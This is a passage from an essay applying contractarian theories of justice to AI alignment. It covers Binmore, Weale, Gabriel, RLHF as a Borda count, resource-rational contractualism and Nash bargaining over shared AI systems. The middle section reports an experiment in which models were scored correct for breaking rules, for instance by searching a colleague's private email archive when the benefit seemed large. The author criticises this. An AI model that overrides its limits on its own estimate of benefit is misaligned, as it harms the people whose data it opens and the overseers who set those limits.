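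Binmore's best evidence for a natural sense of fairness comes from societies that lived purely by hunting and gathering into the twentieth century. Across the world, they had no bosses and shared food, especially meat, very equally. Binmore also notes that people hid food when they thought they could get away with it. Ślepowroński cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's finding that such groups keep would-be leaders in check by mocking, ostracising and sometimes killing them. Since equality takes this much effort to maintain, it may depend more on the group's ability to gang up on one person than on an inborn rule of fairness.

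Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, raises a related objection, that Binmore's theory cannot easily explain why people evolved a sense of justice. Binmore assumes that people care only about themselves, so he has to claim that hunter-gatherers watched one another closely enough to stop cheating. But if they did, Seabright argues, a sense of justice would have given nobody an advantage.

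Binmore also hopes that people will use the original position for large political reforms, although he repeatedly warns against applying the customs of small groups to whole societies. In a large state, his theory gives C no independent claim, because fairness norms balance people's power and she has none. It protects D only if he can disrupt what A and B are doing. Because Binmore doesn't assume a duty of justice, his theory offers little to the people who most need one.

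### Agreements among people of roughly equal power

If hunter-gatherers were equal because nobody could dominate the rest, a theorist might do better to study such groups than to imagine a veil of ignorance. The British political theorist Albert Weale does something like this in *Democratic Justice and the Social Contract* (2013). He takes as his models communities that manage a shared resource, such as a fishery or a mountain pasture. Each member wants as much as possible, but all need the resource to last, and no group is strong enough to get its way without compromise. Weale treats the rules they adopt as evidence of what self-interested people accept when power is roughly equal.

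From these cases he derives the principle that producers should keep the full fruits of their labour, provided that everyone has roughly equal access to the means of production. What this means for the farmers depends largely on why A earns 40 alone and B earns 10. If A has better soil, equal access to land would remove her advantage, whereas Gauthier's proviso would not necessarily do so. If she is a better farmer, she keeps what her skill produces. *Just Returns?* (Weale 2015) adds that circumstances matter, since hunters close to starvation may all be better off dividing the kill equally.

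In most societies power is unequal, and there Weale holds that justice requires the strong to treat the weak as though they were equally powerful. Matravers asks why anyone should copy Weale's fishing villages rather than a more unequal community whose members also gain from its rules. He thinks Weale chose these examples because Weale already believed that justice involves equality.

Weale replies with an analogy from physics. Just as scientists explain heat as the movement of molecules, he explains justice as what people would accept if they had equal power. Equal power is a fact about people's relations, not a moral value, so he hasn't assumed his conclusion. This answers the charge that he uses a moral term in his explanation, but it doesn't oblige the aristocrat to accept the explanation. Scientists could test their account of heat by measurement, but evidence from a fishing village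 couldn't show that someone is mistaken to deny that justice has anything to do with equal power.

The strong may also ask why they should act as though they were weaker than they are. Jeff Howard, one of Weale's critics, proposed basing the theory on human dignity, and Weale replied that a powerful person could still ask "what is that to me?" That person could ask the same about Weale's own theory. Weale answers that people have a common interest in rules against harms such as murder and overfishing, even if each could sometimes gain by breaking them, and that good citizens come to follow such rules for their own sake. Matravers suggests that the powerful might also restrain themselves because their position could change, or because others can hurt anyone in a complex society. He admits that where inequalities are very great, the worse-off may never become able to disrupt the arrangement.

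Weale's theory is most useful to a weak party, who can compare an actual bargain with what people in B's position get where nobody dominates. It offers C much less. Weale denies that anyone has a right in justice to a share of another person's product, and he defends the welfare state as prudent insurance against the hazards of a lifetime. An insurance scheme gives people no obvious reason to cover someone born needing care. Weale hopes the theory, once fully developed, will deal with all such cases.

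The communities Weale studies also tend to exclude outsiders. The economist Elinor Ostrom found that people who manage a shared resource well usually need a clear boundary between members and everyone else. D may be outside that boundary. Chiara Cordelli, another of Weale's critics, suggested giving people harmed by pollution from a neighbouring country a vote in that country. Weale thinks this would create a different electorate for every issue, and he prefers negotiation between the countries' representatives. He would judge whether the terms are fair by looking at international agreements among countries of roughly equal power. A poor country downstream could use such an agreement to show that its neighbour was treating it unjustly, but it would still need some way to make the neighbour respond.

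Weale has no such model for people not yet born, because no living community bargains on equal terms with a later generation. He can only say that generations overlap, and that some of the people climate change will harm are already alive.

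## Whose values a shared AI system should serve

People in a fishing village can negotiate their own rules, but the millions of people who use the same few AI systems have mostly never met, and they disagree about religion, animals and justice. One may ask an assistant to plan a wedding with kosher meat, while another asks it to help close the slaughterhouse that supplies the meat. The developer's choices affect how the assistant answers both.

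*Alignment* is the attempt to make AI systems act on human intentions or values. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) separates the technical task of getting values into a machine from the task of choosing those values. Training a system on human behaviour still requires the developer to choose whose behaviour to use and whether to leave anyone out. Gabriel also doubts that discovering the true moral theory would settle which values to choose. Its discoverers could not prove it to everyone else, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it.

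He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles and considers three options. Developers could rely on principles that people already share, such as human rights. They could ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, or they could combine individual views through something like a vote.

Power can easily distort a search for shared principles. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 ethical codes for AI that found agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But the largest group of codes came from companies, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. The agreement may mainly reflect what organisations with the means to write a code have in common. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil of ignorance would ask for safety and probably for human control, and might insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. In a later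 talk, *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel argued that principles produced by fair processes are the right target for alignment.

In practice, developers use something closer to a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare answers and the system learns to give the kind they prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking.

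In the hypothetical country with a religious minority of 10 in 100, a Borda count would favor a ban on unstunned slaughter. The 90 rank the ban first, limits second and no limits third, and the 10 rank them in reverse order. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the ban gets 180 points, the limits 100 and no limits 20. Harsanyi's chooser preferred the limits because the ban hurts the minority so badly. The Borda count uses only the order of the options, so the size of that harm doesn't affect the result.

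Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn similarly about labellers who do not notice antisemitic tropes. They suggest that developers could choose labellers from the people a harm affects most, or give some people a veto, such as copyright holders over the copying of their work. They also reject the goal of one system that serves humanity's combined preferences. Developers answer to investors and governments, so the attempt would more likely produce "a tyranny of creator values". Their alternative is many systems, each following norms that all the relevant stakeholders have negotiated for its role.

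Separate assistants would remove some conflicts. A kosher caterer and an animal charity, for example, could use assistants with different norms. But this would not settle what norms to give a system that inspects slaughterhouses for the state. Negotiated norms also need a fair starting position. A company that can release its product without anyone's agreement has a good fallback, while people who depend on that product for their work may accept almost any terms, even if both are invited as stakeholders.

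### Simulated agreements

Bringing together everyone a decision affects takes a long time, even for a developer who wants to do it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025; published in the IASEAI proceedings in July 2026) proposes that an AI system should estimate what those people would agree to, and decide case by case how much effort the estimate deserves. The paper takes the psychological theory that people use shortcuts to approximate agreements and applies it to machines.

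The paper defines a contract as an agreement that self-interested parties freely enter because each expects to do better than with the best alternative. The definition rules out deception, manipulation and coercion. Farmer A therefore could not use her ditch, but she would still get more than B because she has the better farm. In the ideal agreement, the parties have perfect information and unlimited time, and they choose the arrangement x with the largest product of gains:

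Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Here Δu is each person's gain over a "non-cooperative baseline", another name for the fallback. As in the psychological theory, the ideal is the Nash solution, applied here to N people. Levine and colleagues add that much of their proposal would still hold under a different standard, such as Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection.

A system can save effort by simulating a negotiation instead of holding one, or by reusing the result of an earlier one. It can also simplify what the parties negotiate about, by settling on a general rule instead of deciding each case separately. The paper's example of such a rule is a town's ban on noise after 10 p.m. If all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, a system that treats the ban as a rough substitute for their agreement would allow the party.

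To choose a method m, the system compares the expected product of gains with the cost C of using that method, and picks the method with the highest value of

E[Δu₁(x_m) × … × Δu_N(x_m) − C(m, x_m)]

Suppose a system scores each method by the product it yields minus the effort it takes. Following a rule yields 100 and takes 1, for a score of 99. A simulation takes 20 and has a 30 percent chance of finding an arrangement with a product of 200; otherwise the product is still 100. Its expected score is 130 − 20 = 110, so the system should simulate. If the chance is only 10 percent, the expected score is 90 and the system should follow the rule.

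The formula is flawed because, unlike the Nash solution, it depends on the units used to measure utility. If a designer multiplies both people's utilities by ten, the product of their gains rises a hundredfold while the costs stay the same. Even a 10 percent chance would then justify the simulation. Whoever sets the units therefore decides how often the system looks beyond its rules, and bargaining theory gives no basis for choosing the units.

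### What the experiment tested

Levine and colleagues used 130 short cases to develop their prompts and another 240 to test how AI agents would decide. In one development case, a stranger offers Hank $1 million to replace a flower in his absent neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one. In another, the stranger offers Hank ten cents to pour concrete down the neighbour's drains. In one of the agent cases, an assistant could search a colleague's private email archive while she is unreachable. The search would rescue a project on which her job and the team's $1.2 million bonus pool depend.

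In half of the agent cases, which the researchers called hard, breaking a rule would do little harm and bring a large benefit. They counted breaking it as the correct answer. In the 120 easy cases the benefit was small and went only to the rule-breaker, so the correct answer was to keep the rule. They ran four models from 2025 (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini) with four prompts:

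- One asked for a yes or no and gave no advice on how to decide.
- One told the model to find the obvious rules and apply them.
- One told it to simulate a negotiation that would maximise mutual benefit.
- One told it to choose between rules and simulation, depending on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

All the models were nearly perfect on the easy cases. On the hard ones, the rule-based prompt had low accuracy, while the simulated negotiation was nearly perfect but used the most text. Letting the model choose gave results in between. The model was highly accurate on easy cases with little text, and it used more simulation on hard ones. Having the choice helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

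These results show that a prompt can change how a model reasons about such cases. They are much weaker evidence that the answers are right, because the researchers graded the answers by mutual benefit, which the simulation prompt had told the models to maximise. A model that broke rules whenever the gain was large and the damage small would have scored just as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models tested, also helped to write the agent cases.

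Hank's neighbour has a better complaint. He would happily give up a flower for a share of $1 million, and a simulated negotiation would give him that share. But in the story Hank may spend the money as he likes, so the neighbour may come home to a plastic flower and no money. Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody, and his objection is especially strong when one side gets the benefits of the imagined deal and the other is never paid. A system that relied on such agreements should at least have to arrange the compensation. Letting an AI agent open private files whenever it concludes that the owner would not mind is also an obvious risk.

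The researchers did not vary bargaining power, so the experiment does not show how these models would divide a benefit between a strong party and a weak one.

### How power enters the shortcuts

Levine and colleagues describe seven methods, which they regard as points on a continuum. Power can affect all of them, though in different ways.

| Method | What the system does | Where power can enter |
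|---|---|---|
| Actual bargaining | Helps the people affected to negotiate | Who attends, how skilled they are and who can afford to wait |
| Virtual bargaining | Simulates a negotiation between models of those people | The fallbacks in the simulation |
| Implied valuation | Works out how much an action seems to value each person's welfare | Whose resentment the system tries to avoid |
| Universalisation | Imagines everyone acting on the same rule | Rules that cost some people far more than others |
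| Precedents | Copies judgments about similar cases | Who made those judgments |
| Stored welfare weights | Adds up people's welfare using fixed weights | Who set the weights |
| Stored rules | Applies a rule from an earlier agreement | How strong each side was at the time |

Better information makes some of these problems worse. A simulation with perfect information would detect when a cautious farmer was pretending to be bold. In the earlier example, it would give B 26.7 units, whereas a successful bluff could have brought him 35. An AI that knows its users well may therefore take away one of the few tactics that weak parties have.

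Methods that take less effort than working out the ideal agreement can treat poor people more generously. Levine and colleagues suggest weighting everyone's welfare equally as a reasonable default when a system uses stored weights. In the example of the rich baker, the poor customer would then get her bread free, whereas the ideal agreement makes her pay. Under the theory, the free loaf is an error accepted to save effort. Someone who thinks the customer should get the bread free will conclude that the theory has the wrong ideal.

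Levine and colleagues also see it as an advantage that a system can revise its stored rules by simulating the negotiation again when circumstances change. That would help if people's needs or values had changed. But if B's fallback had worsened, the new simulation would give him worse terms, even if no one had threatened him.

Gabriel and Franklin, two of the paper's authors, have since proposed a modified version of the theory for finding AI principles, with more emphasis on impartial deliberation, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue in *The missing moral content in contractarian models* that the psychological theory confuses contractarianism with contractualism, and that strategic self-interest cannot explain people's judgments about unequal encounters without independent standards of fairness. Their point is about psychology, but it matters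 even more for a machine, since its designers can choose whether it imitates contractarian or contractualist reasoning.

### Adding gains or multiplying them

Even a designer who sets bargaining power aside must decide how to combine people's interests. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared two rules, adding up the benefits to each group and multiplying them. They asked Americans to choose the best compromise among three health proposals that each affected three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal saves two of the groups $101 each per medical visit and the third $1, while another saves each group $51. The unequal proposal scores higher when the benefits are added (203 to 153), but the equal one scores higher when they are multiplied (132,651 to 10,201).

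The table shows how often people chose each rule's answer when the rules disagreed. Each row covers 216 responses, and guessing would produce about 72 for each rule. The area chart made the sums easy to see, and the volume chart did the same for the products.

| Visual aid | Chose the product's answer | Chose the sum's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 165 | 26 |
| Volume chart | 145 | 38 |
| Both charts | 158 | 24 |
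| None | 116 | 37 |

People preferred the product even with a chart that favoured the sum. They also preferred it to a rule that helps the worst-off group most and to sums with a penalty for inequality. The result without charts is less reliable because many participants seem to have found the bare numbers hard to follow. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses without a chart chose it.

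Moore and colleagues gave the same task to a 2023 version of GPT-4, with verbal descriptions of the rules instead of charts. It preferred the product more strongly than people did. But in simple scenarios where the rules agreed, it mostly did no better than chance at choosing their answer, so it was probably not reasoning as people do. These findings may not apply to current models.

How often the choice of rule matters depends on the scenarios. The rules disagreed in 17 percent of the scenarios that Moore and colleagues generated at random, but in only 89 of 12,600 (about 0.7 percent) from the Moral Machine, a large survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars.

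Multiplying the groups' scores can protect a small minority better than adding them. In the slaughter example, each group's score can first be raised to the power of its share of the population, as Moore and colleagues do for groups of different sizes. With a minority of 5 in 100, the limits then score 73.2 and the ban 72.9, whereas the ban scored higher when the scores were added. With a minority of 4, the ban scores higher under multiplication too, so the protection still depends on the minority's size.

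These findings do not show that people want AI systems to respect bargaining power, because all the groups in the study had the same fallback and number of members. In those conditions, the Nash product mostly favours equality. It gives A a larger share only when somebody enters a better fallback for her. A designer who cites the study to support the Nash solution still has to justify the fallbacks.

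### Who counts as a party

Suppose a designer adds C, who needs constant care, to the calculation for the two farmers and sets her fallback at zero. The product of all three gains is greatest when they share the surplus of 50 equally. A gets 56.7, B gets 26.7 and C gets 16.7, although A and B could produce the whole 100 without her. If C got nothing, the product would be zero, so adding her to the calculation in effect gives her a veto over the agreement that she never had.

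The method needs some limit on who counts as a separate party. If the designer also added 1,000 hens as equal parties, A and B would gain about 0.05 units each. A group that registered as three parties instead of one would get three shares. Weights can prevent this, but someone must choose them, and the hens cannot object if their weight is tiny.

One view is that an agreement about a powerful AI system should include only people who could build a rival system or stop this one. The project needs their cooperation, and every additional party reduces their shares and gives them another reason to reject the agreement. An agreement that powerful states or companies reject may protect nobody. This argument is serious if the alternative is a race in which each side skips safety precautions to finish first.

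Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the first superhuman AI should serve all of humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that it should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and only where those wishes largely agree. One of his reasons for including everyone was that the programmers would have no right to take over humanity's future. Another was that people would have a motive to fight over who built the AI if it served only its makers, and less of a motive if every maker would give it the same goal.

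The argument about fighting should persuade a selfish developer, but it covers only people who can fight. C could not, so a developer who cared only about avoiding a fight could leave her out. The argument about taking over humanity's future does cover her, but it depends on believing that this future is as much hers as the developers'. Neither argument directly covers animals, which would count under Yudkowsky's proposal only as far as people, after reflection, wanted them to.

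The case for including only the powerful gets weaker the longer the agreement lasts. South Africa's Black majority eventually gained the power to make its exclusion too difficult to maintain. If an unchangeable system had enforced the 1902 settlement, strikes and sanctions might have achieved nothing.

In the example of two movements, A and B, that disagreed about religious teaching and shops on the day of rest, the Nash solution gave B 22.5 points when A had a 90 percent chance of winning a fight, and 70 at even odds. Suppose that A has a 90 percent chance today, but B will be as strong as A in ten years. If they can renegotiate then, B gets 22.5 points a year for ten years and 70 a year after that. If they build today's terms into an AI system that nobody can change, B gets 22.5 a year forever. A has most reason to want such a system when it expects to grow weaker.

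Permanence also has an advantage, because a system that held both movements to today's terms would solve the commitment problem that can lead a declining side to attack a rising one. But the rising side would lose the chance to negotiate better terms later. A group that is weak and expects to stay weak has more to gain from permanence, provided the terms include something worth keeping.

Developers now replace their models often, so they can still revise the models' values. The danger would become serious if people gave a system control over armies, courts or the design of its own successors. Everyone not yet born would be among those with no say at that point.

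### What happens without agreement

If negotiations over a shared AI system fail, the strongest developer might release its own system, nobody might release one, or each community might keep the tools it already has. These fallbacks lead to very different agreements. In the example of the two movements, B gets 22.5 points if A would probably impose its own system, but 70 if a coin toss would decide who controls it or if failure would leave both sides with nothing.

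Levine and colleagues' definition requires that nobody coerce anyone, which narrows the choice. A system following the definition should disregard A's 90 percent chance if it comes from an army, but the definition seems to allow a chance that comes from better engineers and more computers. Asking how A came to own the computers leads back to Steiner's question about what A would have had without past injustice, and simulating today's bargainers cannot answer that question.

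A designer can enter any fallback in the formula but cannot make A accept the result. Using the coin toss as the fallback gives A 80 points, but A can expect 90 by refusing. A will therefore accept such an agreement only if a government can prevent A from going ahead alone, or if A cares about more than winning.

### How high a floor can go

A has to give up less under a floor. Suppose the agreement must give B at least 30 points, more than the 22.5 B would get under the Nash solution. Y is worth 70 points to B and 20 to A, so B needs three sevenths of Y to reach the floor. A keeps X and the other four sevenths of Y, which together are worth 91.4 points to A. A accepts because its fallback is worth only 90.

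If the floor is 40, B needs four sevenths of Y, which leaves A with 88.6 points, so A does better by refusing. The highest floor A will accept out of self-interest is 35, which gives B half of Y and leaves A with exactly 90. Under Moehler's version of a floor, B's 30 points would also become B's fallback in the rest of the bargain. B would then get 32.5 and A 90.7, but the limit of 35 would stay the same.

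The limit depends on A's fallback. If a is A's chance of winning in percent, and lies between 80 and 100, the most that B can get with A's willing consent is

3.5 × (100 − a)

Each percentage point off A's chance of imposing its own system therefore raises the possible floor by 3.5 points. A law that cut the chance from 90 to 85 percent would raise the possible floor from 35 to 52.5 and B's ordinary share under the Nash solution from 22.5 to about 33.8. Restricting what a developer is allowed to do without agreement may protect users with little power more than asking it to be generous in the negotiation.

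Some reasons for a higher floor do not depend on A's interests. Gabriel has argued that egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI in some contexts, where systems must support citizens' rights and meet a standard of public justification, and designers must pay particular attention to the worst-off. If B needs 40 points to live decently, that argument supports a floor of 40 whatever A's fallback is. But A would then have a duty to accept the floor rather than an incentive, so somebody has to be able to enforce it.

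The example also assumes that A knows its own chances. If A wrongly believes it is certain to win, it will refuse every floor. An independent estimate of what each side could do alone would then help B more than another argument about justice.

### Who speaks for those who cannot negotiate

Levine and colleagues suggest that several AI systems, each representing a different stakeholder, could debate a question, and that a human committee could accept or reject the result. Some of the systems could represent people like C, animals or future generations. They would need no rest or salary, which would remove one practical excuse for leaving these groups out.

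A client who cannot speak cannot correct an AI that represents them badly. A farmer can complain or find another AI, but when an AI represents a hen, its developer decides what the hen wants, and as the Dutch chief rabbi said about stunning, nobody can ask the animal. Evidence about pain and behaviour can narrow disagreement over what the hen wants, but it cannot settle how a painless death compares with a longer life. Two honest developers might therefore build AIs that argue for quite different things on behalf of the same hen.

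Unequal negotiating agents create a similar problem for people who can speak. Suppose A's agent is more skilled than B's, giving A a bargaining weight of 0.7 against B's 0.3. With fallbacks of 90 and 10, A's share rises by about 1.4 points, from 93.6 to 95, while B's falls by 5, from 22.5 to 17.5. If better agents cost more, people with poor fallbacks will usually have worse agents too.

One remedy is to give both sides the same agent. Contractarians have struggled to show that rational bargainers must treat each other symmetrically, but a designer can build that symmetry into the agent. But A would need a reason to use the shared agent when a better one is for sale, such as a rule that courts will enforce only agreements made through the shared agent. The two sides would also still bargain from unequal positions if one would fare worse than the other without an agreement.

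An advocate also needs something to bargain with. Like D, the farmer downstream, C would gain little from just having a place in the talks. Her advocate can describe her needs very well and still lose if the others are allowed to go ahead without its consent. C would be safer if she were guaranteed a minimum when the parties failed to agree, and if her advocate could block any proposal that gave her less.

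An advocate for people born later could ask for a right to revise the rules, since nobody knows what those people will want. A shared AI system could have a regular review, as the Dutch agreement on slaughter does. The review would have to exclude the guaranteed minimum, or a party that had grown stronger could use it to lower that minimum.
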